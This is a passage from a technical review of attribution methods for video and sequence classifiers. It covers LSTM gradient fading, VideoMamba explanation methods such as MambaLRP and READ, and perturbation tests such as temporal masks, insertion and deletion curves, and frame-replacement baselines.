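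With the block in the first 30 steps, a standard LSTM had an overlap of 0.000. But its accuracy was only 53.4%, close to guessing, so it had not learned to use the block and there was little to explain. With the block in steps 30 to 70, the overlap was again 0.000, but the accuracy was 98.6%, so the network must have used the block even though the gradient did not show it. Saturation could be part of the reason. If 40 steps all supply the same evidence, a small change in one of them may hardly affect the result.

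Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM a weighted combination of all inputs so far at each step, instead of only the newest one, so the gradient has a direct path from the last step to every earlier input. This raised the overlap to 0.103 for the early block and 0.124 for the middle one, with 100% accuracy on both. But it requires training a new network, whose map does not explain the original network.

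A more realistic test used brain scans of volunteers who performed one of two tasks for 38 time steps and then rested for 10. The networks had to classify which task each volunteer had performed. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet among the features ranked in the top tenth by the standard LSTM's gradient, more than 70% came from the rest period. Removing those top-ranked features lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features marked by the input-cell attention network lowered it by 6%. The standard LSTM had therefore used earlier evidence that its gradient ranked too low. The same could happen in a video clip whose action ends a few frames before the clip does.

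Reading a sequence in both directions helps separate fading from a real difference in content. In the film reviews, Arras, Montavon and colleagues found most of the relevance in the second half of the sentence, where they suggest reviewers tend to put their verdict. For the "neutral" label, however, relevance in the forward and backward LSTMs was highest for the words each had read last, at opposite ends of the sentence. If the peak moves to the other end when the reading direction changes, it is due more to the network than to the words.

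### A benchmark on synthetic time series

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) published a larger study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 synthetic datasets, none containing video, in which they knew which features and time steps were informative. They applied gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, to LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy.

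To test a ranking, they replaced its highest-ranked features with new noise from the process that had generated the data. This avoids inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs), on which a network's response may be misleading. For the LSTM, the resulting drop in accuracy did not clearly differ between the explanation methods and random scores.

Across all the architectures, the methods were better at finding the informative time steps than the informative features within a step. They often marked nearly every feature of an important step. If this carries over to video, whole-frame scores may be more reliable than the pixel maps behind them. It may not, because a frame has far more values than the 50 features in these series, and neighbouring pixels are closely related.

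Ismail and colleagues also proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which works with any of the methods. It blanks one time step, recomputes the whole map and takes the total change as that step's score. It then does the same for single features within the important steps and multiplies the two scores. For a temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was in a fixed place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved between examples. The method requires computing at least one extra map per time step.

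Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on medical time series in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* and judged several of them still too unreliable to trust.

### VideoMamba and MambaLRP

The most detailed recent work on recurrent video models concerns selective state-space models, whose selection mechanism comes from *Mamba* (2023). *VideoMamba* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a video classifier on this mechanism. It cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and arranges the tokens frame by frame in a single sequence that starts with a learned class token. Sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 3,136 patches, so the sequence has 3,137 tokens.

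The network has 24 or 32 blocks, depending on its size, and each block scans the line both forwards and backwards. After the last block, the classifier takes only the class token as input. This token is first in the line, so it cannot receive anything from the video in a forward scan. A backward scan reaches it last, after every frame, so all the information about the clip that gets to the classifier comes through the backward scans.

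In simplified notation, each scan updates its state at position s by

hₛ = āₛ ⊙ hₛ₋₁ + Δₛ·Bₛ·uₛ, with āₛ = exp(Δₛ·A)

and outputs Cₛ·hₛ, which a separate output gate then multiplies. The input sets Δ, B and C, while A is a learned negative constant. A token with a large step size Δ writes more of itself into the state and also erases more of what was there. Frame 2 did the same in the three-frame example when it set its gate to 0.

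Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted relevance propagation to such models. They started from the gradient multiplied by the input and found three places where the total relevance changed between layers. In two of them, the scan and the activation function, the cause was coefficients that depend on the input, which they treated as constants. The third was the output gate. If a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, the plain method gives each factor a relevance of 6, or 12 in total, whereas MambaLRP gives each a relevance of 3. The gate therefore gets a share of the relevance, unlike under the LSTM rule, but the coefficients inside the scan get none.

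Holding the scan coefficients fixed improved the explanations considerably. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested an image classifier by measuring the difference in effect between covering the least relevant regions first and covering the most relevant ones first. A larger difference is better. MambaLRP scored 4.715. It scored 0.144, close to random, without the rule for the scan, and 4.022 without the rule for the output gate. Fixing the coefficients leaves out a real effect, but letting the raw gradient pass through them gave much worse explanations. These tests used text and images.

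### READ: unrolling the scan

READ, which Trędowicz and colleagues designed for video, needs one forward pass and no gradients through the network. Once a clip has fixed the coefficients, the state that the class token receives at the end of a backward scan is a plain sum over all positions:

h(end) = Σₛ qₛ, with qₛ = (product of all later ā) ⊙ Δₛ·Bₛ·uₛ

Each qₛ is what one position added to the state, reduced by every later step. The same calculation gave each of the three frames a contribution of 1, but here it uses vectors instead of single numbers.

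The next step turns these vectors into scores for a class. Each block adds its output to a running vector for the class token, and the classifier takes the final vector as input. The classifier normalises the vector's length before applying its weights, so a contribution that only makes the vector longer leaves the logit unchanged and should score zero. Multiplying each contribution directly by the classifier's weights for the class can give it a nonzero score.

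The gradient of the logit ignores such contributions, but it is accurate only for small changes. The median block changed the vector by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along each block's change to the vector, much as integrated gradients does along a path from a baseline. On Kinetics-400, replacing the classifier's weights with this averaged direction raised the faithfulness of the full space-time map from 0.414 to 0.452, on a measure where random scores get about −0.03.

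Before each scan, a short convolution mixes every token with the three before it in scan order, so the signal at one position partly belongs to its neighbours. READ then corrects for this by using the convolution's weights to reassign credit to those neighbours. The average shift is 1.16 patches, and the correction stays within a frame, so it matters more for locating evidence in space than in time.

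READ also cleans up the map by keeping only the 96 channels in each block with the largest weights for the class. It then reduces the score of any patch whose contributions have opposite signs. For example, contributions of +3 and −1 sum to a score of 2, while their absolute values sum to 4. READ multiplies the score by the square of the ratio between these sums, (2/4)², which reduces it from 2 to 0.5.

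Finally, READ computes the frame profile. Averaging the patch scores in a frame would favour frames near the end of the scan, whose tokens have faded least. READ therefore also computes each frame's reach, which is how much could arrive from that position whatever the frame showed, and divides:

frame score = mean patch score / √(mean reach)

A frame with a mean score of 0.6 and a reach of 4 gets 0.3, so it ranks below a frame with a mean score of 0.4 and a reach of 1.

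The decomposition is exact for the state at the end of a scan within one block, but only approximate for the final class score. Later blocks transform the outputs of earlier blocks, but READ treats those contributions as if they passed through unchanged. After a few blocks, a token at a position in frame 5 also contains information from other frames, but READ still attributes its whole contribution to frame 5. Late layers of 3D convolutional networks have the same problem.

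### Why the first frame can score highest

The backward scan runs from the last frame to the first, which comes just before the class token. The first frame therefore has the fewest later steps to weaken it, like the last input in the three-frame example, which counted fully while the earlier ones shrank.

Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often each attribution method gave its highest score to the first of 16 frames, which would happen in 6.2% of clips by chance. For the small version of VideoMamba on Kinetics-400, the figure was 86.7% for Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), 67.0% for MambaLRP, 28.0% for READ and 14.7% for integrated gradients. On Something-Something V2, it was 35.7% for MambaLRP and 6.7% for READ, which is close to chance.

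Part of this preference for early frames does not depend on a video's content, since it also appeared in clips of pure noise. With the Something-Something V2 model, MambaLRP's scores fell from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and frame number, compared with 0.07 for READ. With the Kinetics-400 model, READ still showed some of the preference, with a correlation of −0.29 compared with −0.51 for MambaLRP.

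A method may sometimes be right to favour the first frame. If early frames fade less on their way to the classifier, they may have more influence on the prediction, and dividing by reach could hide this. Testing this requires changing the frames and measuring how the class score changes.

### How READ compares with other methods

Trędowicz and colleagues ranked the frames of each clip. In one run, they blanked the clip with an average colour and restored its frames, starting with the highest-ranked. In another, they removed frames from the full clip in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the class probability rises quickly as frames are restored and falls quickly as they are removed. The measure is the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the removal curve. The table gives the results for the small version of VideoMamba, along with the share of COIN clips in which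 the top frame fell inside an annotated step and the computational overhead of one explanation.

| Method | Faithfulness over time: Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN | Top frame in annotated step (COIN) | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | 44.3% | – | – |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 17.7% | 104 ms | 2.79 GB |
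| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 46.0% | 973 ms | 2.70 GB |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 47.3% | 76 ms | 3.46 GB |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 53.3% | 67 ms | 1.72 GB |

READ was clearly ahead of MambaLRP on COIN and barely ahead on Kinetics-400, except with the smallest model, where MambaLRP led on both. On Something-Something V2, where the direction of events matters most, MambaLRP was better at all three model sizes, despite favouring the first frame more often. READ did worse there partly because of the corrections and adjustments it makes after the class projection. Removing them raised its score on that dataset from 0.154 to 0.174 but lowered it on Kinetics-400 from 0.144 to 0.128. MambaLRP also ranked regions within frames more faithfully throughout. On Kinetics-400, for example, it scored 0.536 against READ's 0.433.

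COIN consists of instructional videos with the start and end of each step marked. Only 706 test clips remained because many videos are no longer on YouTube, and the timing test used 300 of them. READ's top frame fell inside an annotated step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores. The improvement was 6 to 9 percentage points, and with 300 clips each success rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The share of positive relevance inside the step is a steadier measure, and it was about 60% for READ, 55% to 57% for MambaLRP and 50% for random scores.

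Layer-CAM did far worse than random, probably because its peak fell on the first frame in 72% of COIN clips, and instructional videos often start before the first step. Part of READ's lead in this test may come from avoiding the first frame. As with excitation backprop, the test assumes that the network used the frames that people would mark.

The time savings depend on the implementation. The original MambaLRP code took about 15 seconds per clip, and the 76 milliseconds in the table come from a faster version that Trędowicz and colleagues wrote. READ's clearer advantage is memory. A variant that processes one block at a time needs only 0.05 GB of extra memory and produces the same map in 95 milliseconds.

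All four methods passed the weight-randomisation check on Something-Something V2, with correlations of at most 0.06 between the maps before and after randomisation. A harder control compared the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, which should differ if the explanation is specific to the class. Their correlation was 0.32 for integrated gradients, 0.45 for READ, 0.70 for MambaLRP and 0.71 for Layer-CAM. These results favour READ over MambaLRP for explaining a choice between "left to right" and "right to left", although two classes can also share much of their real evidence.

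### What the fixed gates leave out

In another control relevant to the problem of fixed gates, Trędowicz and colleagues processed one clip while replacing some of the network's internal values with those from a second clip. When they replaced only the output gates, the network predicted the second clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something V2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they instead replaced the scan coefficients Δ, B and C, it did so in at most 2% of pairs.

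They take this as support for READ, because READ keeps the output gate, which carries the class, as a fixed scaling. But the frames also shape the output gate through the earlier blocks, and READ does not attribute this effect to them, even though the gate is the part of the network that most influences the class. The scan coefficients also matter. With A's coefficients in place, the class scores no longer resembled those of clip B, with a correlation of only 0.26 on Something-Something V2. The experiment covered 40 pairs of clips per dataset.

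Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give the coefficients a share of their own. Like DeepLIFT, their method explains the difference between the logit for an input and the logit for a reference input. When both factors of a product a·b change from their reference values a₀ and b₀, by Δa and Δb, it divides the joint effect equally:

share of a = b₀·Δa + ½·Δa·Δb

share of b = a₀·Δb + ½·Δa·Δb

In the three-frame example, the reference is a blank clip in which every frame adds 0 and every gate is 0.5. At frame 2, the gate changes from 0.5 to 0 and the old state from 0 to 4. The gate's share is −1 and the old state's is +1. The last update halves both, so frame 1 gets 0.5, and frame 2 gets 1 for its content and −0.5 for its gate. Frame 3 gets 1, and the total is still 2. Frame 1 now has some credit for content that would have counted if frame 2 had not erased it, and frame 2's score is lower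 because it erased that content.

Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT only on image classifiers. It was more faithful than MambaLRP on both networks they tried when they covered image regions with an average colour, but it had no clear advantage when they blurred the regions instead. They also found that the shares of the separate mechanisms add up exactly but do not predict how the logit changes when one intervenes on those mechanisms.

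## Finding the frames that matter by freezing, reversing or removing them

Perturbation methods alter the clip and record how the class score changes. They need little or no access to the network's internals, so the same test works on both 3D convolutional and recurrent networks. But most video networks need a fixed number of frames, so removed frames need replacements, which can also affect the score.

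### A learned temporal mask

A clip of 16 frames has 65,536 possible subsets of frames, too many to test one by one. Mänttäri and colleagues search for the important frames by gradient descent. Their mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each frame. A value of 0 leaves the frame as it is, a value of 1 freezes it by putting a copy of the previous frame in its place, and values in between blend the two:

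x′ₜ = (1 − mₜ)·xₜ + mₜ·x′ₜ₋₁

Each copy comes from the previous frame of the already altered clip, so a run of ones in the mask repeats a single frame. With the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, frames 1 to 6 become 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6. The first frame has no frame before it, so it never changes.

The mask should lower the class score as much as possible while freezing few frames, preferably in one stretch. The loss to minimise has a term for each of these aims:

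L = λ₁·Σₜ mₜ + λ₂·Σₜ |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|^β + F(x′)

The λ₁ term penalizes longer masks. The λ₂ term penalizes every change between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered masks. F(x′) is the class score that remains, here a probability. For Something-Something V2, Mänttäri and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.01, λ₂ to 0.02 and β to 3. If all mask values are 0 or 1, each frozen frame adds 0.01 to the penalty and each edge of a frozen stretch adds 0.02. Freezing six consecutive frames in the middle of the clip gives a penalty of 0.10, and freezing ten gives 0.14. The four extra frames are worth including only if they lower the probability by more than 0.04.

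The search starts from a block in the middle of the clip and runs for 300 steps. At each step, the Adam optimiser adjusts one unrestricted number per frame, which a sigmoid function converts to a mask value between 0 and 1. Applying a threshold to the final mask values then determines which frames count as marked.

With the published settings, the final mask may depend heavily on the starting block. Adam usually moves each number by no more than about the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.001, each would move by at most about 0.3 over 300 steps. The sigmoid that turns these numbers into mask values has a slope of at most 0.25, so each mask value would change by less than 0.08.

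The other operation, reversal, plays each marked stretch backwards. If the mask marks frames 2 to 4 in a six-frame clip, the new order is 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 6. Reversal keeps all the content, whereas freezing removes the content of the frozen frames along with the motion.

Reversing part of a clip can leave much of its order intact. In one clip of two objects moving apart, freezing the marked frames lowered I3D's probability from 0.994 to 0.083, but reversing them lowered it only to 0.856. I3D may have been insensitive to the direction of movement, or the unmarked frames may have been enough for the prediction if they still showed the objects close together at the start and far apart at the end.

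### Comparing I3D with a ConvLSTM

In 2020, Mänttäri and colleagues used these masks to compare I3D with a three-layer ConvLSTM, training both from scratch on Something-Something V2. For contrast, they also trained I3D and a two-layer ConvLSTM on KTH Actions, a small dataset of six actions, such as boxing and running, filmed against plain backgrounds. They measured classification performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

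| Network and dataset | F1, forwards | F1, backwards | Mean mask length | Mean drop ratio | Mean drop difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Something-Something V2 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 6.2 of 16 frames | 8.4 | 0.20 |
| ConvLSTM, Something-Something V2 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 9.9 of 16 frames | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| I3D, KTH | 0.86 | 0.80 | 10.6 of 32 frames | 81.4 | 0.57 |
| ConvLSTM, KTH | 0.84 | 0.78 | 15.2 of 32 frames | 17.4 | 0.22 |

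The F1 scores are top-1 scores for the whole test or validation set. The mask results for Something-Something V2 come from 1,575 clips in eleven classes, and those for KTH come from 863 clips.

When whole clips were played backwards, both networks lost nearly four fifths of their F1 score on Something-Something V2, but only about 7% on KTH. Both networks are therefore sensitive to the direction of time when the classes require it, and about equally so on this test. The test kept the original labels even where reversal turns one class into another, so the drop may include predictions that were correct for the reversed clips. *TraCE* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether reversal makes the predicted direction switch between left and right or between up and down.

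The drop ratio compares the effects of the two perturbations on the same marked frames:

drop ratio = (original score − frozen score) / (original score − reversed score)

The preprint misprints this formula with the same difference in the numerator and denominator, but the conference version is correct. A ratio of 4 means that freezing lowered the score four times as much as reversing did. The drop difference is the reversed score minus the frozen score.

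Mänttäri and colleagues infer from the shorter masks that I3D responds to short, specific events. They conclude from the higher drop ratio and difference that it is less sensitive to reversal than the ConvLSTM. They propose that I3D compresses the clip into a few high-level features, so disturbing one of them can change the prediction drastically. The ConvLSTM passes states from the whole sequence to its classifier, so a perturbation would have to cover more frames to have the same effect.

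The average drop ratio is unstable because the ratio becomes very large when reversal barely changes the score. The table leaves out clips in which either drop was 0.001 or less. When Mänttäri and colleagues lowered that limit to 10⁻⁹, I3D's average rose from 8.4 to 215, with a standard deviation of 6,346, while the ConvLSTM's rose from 2.6 to 4.9. The drop difference is more stable, but it can be larger for a network that starts with higher probabilities.

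The two networks differ in size as well as in how they handle time. I3D has about 12.5 million parameters and the ConvLSTM about 1.3 million, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recurrence from that of size. The small ConvLSTM was still a reasonable choice, because larger ones with up to five layers were not significantly better.

The networks' difference in accuracy is another confound. Mänttäri and colleagues chose the eleven classes because the two networks performed similarly on them, but I3D did better on every one. For "moving something and something closer to each other", I3D's F1 score was 0.77 and the ConvLSTM's was 0.57. The KTH results reduce this concern, because the F1 scores there were almost equal and the ConvLSTM's masks were still longer.

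The most serious problem is that the masks often did not work on the ConvLSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty on mask length often made this model's masks too short to lower the score fully. Their project page gives the scores for 22 further clips, two chosen at random from each class. Freezing lowered I3D's score in all 22, to 0.106 or less. The ConvLSTM's score rose in 5 clips and stayed above 0.1 in 16. In a KTH clip of handclapping, freezing the marked frames lowered I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, while the ConvLSTM's rose from 0.996 to 0.997.

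Low starting scores make the problem worse. If the ConvLSTM gives a class a probability of only 0.11, reducing it to zero lowers the loss by no more than the penalty for a seven-frame mask. The average of 9.9 frames therefore does not measure how many frames the ConvLSTM needed. Its evidence may have been spread over many frames, as Mänttäri and colleagues suggest, or it may have recognised some actions from still content that remained in the clip. The study did not compare the learned masks with random masks of the same length, a test that would have shown whether the frames they covered mattered more than others.

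Mänttäri and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps. On Something-Something V2, I3D's maps averaged 1.6 separate regions per frame, mostly near the centre, and the ConvLSTM's averaged 3.6. On KTH, the averages were 1.1 for I3D and 32.6 for the ConvLSTM. These differences concern locations within a frame, so they add little evidence about which frames mattered, and the same confounds apply.

Overall, freezing a short stretch of frames disrupted this I3D far more than this ConvLSTM. The experiment does not establish that 3D convolutions in general rely on shorter events than recurrent layers do.

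### Masks over space and time

Another approach is to look for the smallest part of a clip that is enough to keep the prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, published in 2021, learn a mask with a value for every pixel of every frame. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with a blurred version. They fix the share v of the clip to keep, for example 10%, and minimise

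λ·‖sort(M) − r‖² − F(x′)

Here sort(M) is the list of mask values from highest to lowest, and r is a list of 1s followed by 0s, in which the share of 1s is v. Suppose a mask has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and the aim is to keep half. The method compares 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 with 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives a penalty of 0.10 before weighting. The penalty pushes the mask towards the target size and towards values near 0 or 1, but it does not affect which pixels the mask keeps. That depends on F, the class probability, which the search tries to raise.

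The share v applies to the whole clip, so some frames can keep many pixels and others almost none. This freedom lets the search find masks that exploit quirks of the network. Searching for the pixels that maximise a probability is much like searching for adversarial patterns, which mean nothing to people but can produce strong responses in a network. Without a temporal constraint, the kept regions jumped around between frames. They also tended to gather in the first and last frames for R(2+1)D, a 3D network that splits each convolution into a spatial and a temporal part, and in the early frames for a network that feeds features from an image classifier to an LSTM.

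Li and colleagues therefore add a smoothness term. They slide a small ellipsoid over the mask in height, width and time, average the mask values inside it, and push the highest averages towards 1. This favours regions that persist over several frames and move gradually, because a scattered mask cannot fill an ellipsoid. They call the full method STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation).

To test how well the method locates an action in time, the researchers joined parts of 100 kitchen videos to neighbouring footage without the labelled action, then checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell inside the action. For R(2+1)D, it did in 34% of the clips without the smoothness term and 47% with it. For the LSTM network, it did in 31% without the term and 49% with it, but excitation backprop did better, at 57%.

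As with the earlier tests of timing, a better match with the labelled action does not prove that the smoother masks are more faithful. The emphasis on the ends of the clip could partly reflect the 3D network's real behaviour, since Anders and colleagues found a similar border effect in C3D with two other methods. The smoothness term also assumes that evidence lasts for several frames, so if a single frame had decided the prediction, the term would tend to spread the explanation over neighbouring frames.

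Li and colleagues also compared how much of each clip the two networks needed in order to keep their original probability. On a set of kitchen videos labelled by object, R(2+1)D needed 6.4% and the LSTM network needed 15.7%. On 24 classes of UCF-101, the figures were 17.0% and 28.0%. This comparison is fairer than the one between I3D and the ConvLSTM in two respects, because the networks had similar accuracy and the masks had to achieve the same result on both.

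However, the LSTM network averaged the class probabilities from all 16 time steps instead of basing its prediction on the last hidden state. If four steps give a class 0.9 and the other twelve give it 0.1, the average is only 0.3, so the network needs evidence at many steps to be confident. This averaging could explain the larger masks without any special property of recurrence. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that when too little of a frame is left, its features are close to zero and the LSTM can hardly use them. They also stopped gradients from passing through the hidden state, so the search for a mask ignored how each frame affected the processing of later ones.

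### Deletion and insertion curves

When the true importance of each frame is unknown, researchers usually compare explanations with insertion and deletion tests, as Trędowicz and colleagues did to compare READ with other methods. Restoring frames from most to least important gives an insertion curve of the class probability, and replacing them in the same order gives a deletion curve. A good ranking has a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve.

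For a clip of four frames, suppose the probabilities after restoring zero to four frames are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 under one ranking, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 under another. The averages, which approximate the areas, are 0.64 and 0.40, so the first ranking is better. One can draw the same curves for pixels or patches instead of whole frames.

The curves do not test order, because every restored frame returns to its original place. The order model in the jar example gives 0 until both "shut" and "open" are present and then gives 1. A model that needs both pictures but accepts them in either order would have the same insertion curve.

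In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, an extended version of their study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined how reliable the curves are. They assumed that a reasonable explanation should beat a random one, and that a good measure should rank methods similarly on different clips. Deletion did badly by these standards, and on average random maps even scored better than Grad-CAM. In one example, deleting 20% of the pixels at random lowered the probability more than deleting the 20% that Grad-CAM marked, although the randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise. Li and colleagues suspect that scattered holes act as adversarial input, and they used only insertion for their main comparison.

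Their standard partly assumes the answer, since Grad-CAM might really have been worse than random on some clips. But their example shows that a drop in probability can come from the pattern of damage as much as from the evidence removed.

Insertion has its own bias toward coarse maps, which restore large connected blocks that look more like normal video than scattered pieces do. On 25 classes of Something-Something V2, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 for R(2+1)D, compared with 0.39 for STEP and 0.11 for random maps, even though Grad-CAM's maps had only two time steps for 16 frames. Li and colleagues suggest that the 3D network relies on regions that continue through time and not on a few separate frames. That is possible, but the bias could also contribute to Grad-CAM's higher score. Grad-CAM had no advantage for a network with an LSTM, where it scored 0.24, STEP scored 0.25 and random maps scored 0.12.

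The smoothness term also helped the 3D network more. It raised STEP's insertion score from 0.355 to 0.389 for R(2+1)D on Something-Something V2, but only from 0.237 to 0.245 for the LSTM network. R(2+1)D may depend more on continuous motion, or it may be more easily disturbed by broken-up input.

### Covering a moving object

Occlusion is a simpler perturbation that covers one region at a time and measures the drop in the class score. In video, a moving object soon leaves a fixed patch. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* moves each patch with the optical flow so it covers the same object from frame to frame. Patches that move alike can cover an object together.

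On UCF-101, with a 3D residual network, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.489, compared with 0.424 for a fixed block. With R(2+1)D, the figures were 0.507 and 0.419. Computing a map took 0.73 seconds, compared with 18.7 seconds for STEP. A version that estimates the drops from a single gradient took 0.30 seconds.

This method is better at finding important objects than important moments, because each patch normally stays on its object for the whole clip. It also leaves some motion visible. For example, a patch that follows a cup across the table hides the cup but still moves from left to right.

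### Sufficient frame subsets

Neighbouring frames are often so similar that removing one barely changes the prediction, even if the network relied on what it showed. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, therefore looks for small groups of frames that are sufficient for the prediction. A group is sufficient if keeping only its frames lowers the class probability by no more than a chosen fraction, usually 10%. For example, if the probability is 0.8 for the full clip, it must be at least 0.72 for the group.

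The search starts with the full clip and tries removing each frame in turn. It permanently removes the frame whose absence leaves the highest probability, then repeats this until no frames are left. It then restores frames, starting with the last one removed and working backwards, until the group is sufficient. To find another group, it removes all the frames of the first group and repeats the search on the rest. Ranking the frames of a 16-frame clip takes 135 runs of the network.

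Each removed frame becomes a copy of the nearest kept frame before it, or of the first kept frame if none comes before it. If the search keeps frames 3 and 6 of an eight-frame clip, the network receives frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. This is the same freezing operation as in the temporal mask, except for the frames before the first kept one.

Wijayasingha tested two 3D convolutional networks on UCF-101: r3d-18, which uses 3D convolutions throughout, and mc3-18, which mixes 2D and 3D convolutions. The tests on Something-Something V2 used two transformers, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer. None of the networks was recurrent, and neither 3D convolutional network was trained on Something-Something V2, where order matters more.

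For mc3-18, the groups had an average of only 1.1 frames. When a group has one frame, the network receives 16 copies of it, so it can make that prediction without any motion or order. This helps explain why mc3-18 recognised only 20% of the videos of people walking on their hands. Nearly 30% of its errors in that class were "handstand pushups", and single frames that were enough for it to predict "handstand pushups" looked much like frames from the walking videos.

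The rankings also did well on insertion curves. For r3d-18, the area under the curve was 0.699, compared with 0.597 for integrated gradients and 0.556 for a random order. For mc3-18, it was 0.764, compared with 0.737 for Grad-CAM and 0.657 for a random order. Part of this lead arises because the search chooses frames by the probability that remains after removals, which is close to what the insertion curve measures.

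Some groups gave a higher probability than the full clip. For mc3-18, the average relative increase was 41%. The removed frames may have supported other classes, or the repeated frames may have exaggerated the evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues also found that masking low-ranked frames could improve VideoMamba's classification. An increase does not necessarily mean that the perturbation failed, but the predictions for the full clip and the group may have different explanations.

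A search can select frames that support a label the network did not choose. In a clip of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack, V-JEPA 2 gave the correct label a probability of only 0.09 and predicted "stuffing something into something". Keeping only the frames selected for the correct label, including one in which the person takes the object back out, raised its probability to 0.91. This result shows that V-JEPA 2 can recognise the pretence from selected frames, but it does not explain the original prediction, because the search removed frames that lowered the correct label's probability.

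The group sizes for the other networks are less certain. The printed values for r3d-18 and V-JEPA 2 are identical at every threshold, and the two transformers have identical scores for how well their groups preserve predictions. At least some of these numbers are probably copying errors.

### What the replacement frames change

All these tests compare the real clip with an altered one. If the altered clip is unlike the network's training data, the score may fall even if the removed frame was unimportant. The usual replacements also differ in what they remove.

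| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or average frame | The frame's content and the motion into and out of it | A flash, with an abrupt change on either side |
| Blurred frame | Fine detail, while coarse shapes and movement remain | A change in sharpness |
| Frozen frames | Their own content and all motion during the stretch | A pause, followed by a jump |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | The frame's own content, but little of a slow movement | Ghost images of moving objects |
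| Shuffled frames | Order and smooth motion, but no content | Movements that never happened |
| Reversed stretch | Order within the stretch, but no content | Jumps at its ends and sometimes impossible events |

A motion filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 responds differently when a frame is blanked, frozen or replaced with the average of its neighbours. Suppose a pixel's brightness over five frames is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The filter gives 2 at each of the three middle frames. Blanking frame 3 changes the brightness to 1, 2, 0, 4, 5 and the outputs to −1, 2 and 5, as if the motion had reversed and then become much faster. Freezing frame 3 gives 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and the outputs 1, 2 and 3, a much smaller disturbance. Averaging its neighbours gives the original value of 3, so the outputs do not change, but nothing has been removed.

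In a recurrent network, a replacement frame also affects the gates, perhaps setting them to values that never occurred in training. Because the gates control what stays in memory, replacing frame 8 may change the prediction partly by making the network lose information about frame 3. Freezing a stretch of frames writes the same content into the hidden state repeatedly.

Wijayasingha measured how much several ways of replacing frames changed the predicted probabilities. For mc3-18 on UCF-101, copying an earlier frame changed them about a third as much as using a blank frame. For V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2, copying changed them a little more than half as much as a blank frame. In both cases, the effect of blending neighbouring frames was between those of copying and using a blank frame. A smaller change is not necessarily better, because a replacement that removed no evidence would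 change the prediction least.

This trade-off also appears in still images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared common replacements, including noise, constant values and shuffled pixels, and found none that removed information well while keeping the image close to normal data. The ranking of explanation methods by deletion changed considerably with the replacement. The paper proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose the first input has a value of 5 and a weight of 1, and the second has a value of 1 and a weight of 2. Setting each input to zero changes the output by 5 and 2 respectively, so the first seems more important. Adding 0.5 to each input instead changes the output by 0.5 and 1, so the second seems more important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that insertion curves depend on the starting input.

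In the image tests, insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, much as Li and colleagues had found for video. But Picard and colleagues do not take this as a sign of reliability, because an insertion curve starts from an artificial image, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far from normal data. The top-ranked methods may just be those that make the image look normal again soonest. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that even black images can produce high confidence. An insertion score computed for video with average-coloured frames could have the same weakness.

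Replacing each removed frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, as Vasu and colleagues do for their frame mask, is a sensible default for studying motion. They reject shuffling because it creates false movements and can fail on circular ones, and blending because it leaves ghost images. But copying removes both a frame's content and its part in a movement, so it cannot show which of the two made the frame matter.

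Shuffling also changes each frame's position in the clip, which matters if the network gives some positions more weight. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) addresses this for video object detectors that label the last frame. Its tests include shuffling all the frames and shuffling all except the last, so that a drop in performance in the second case cannot come from moving the labelled frame. For a recurrent classifier that depends mostly on late frames, keeping the last few in place would serve the same purpose.

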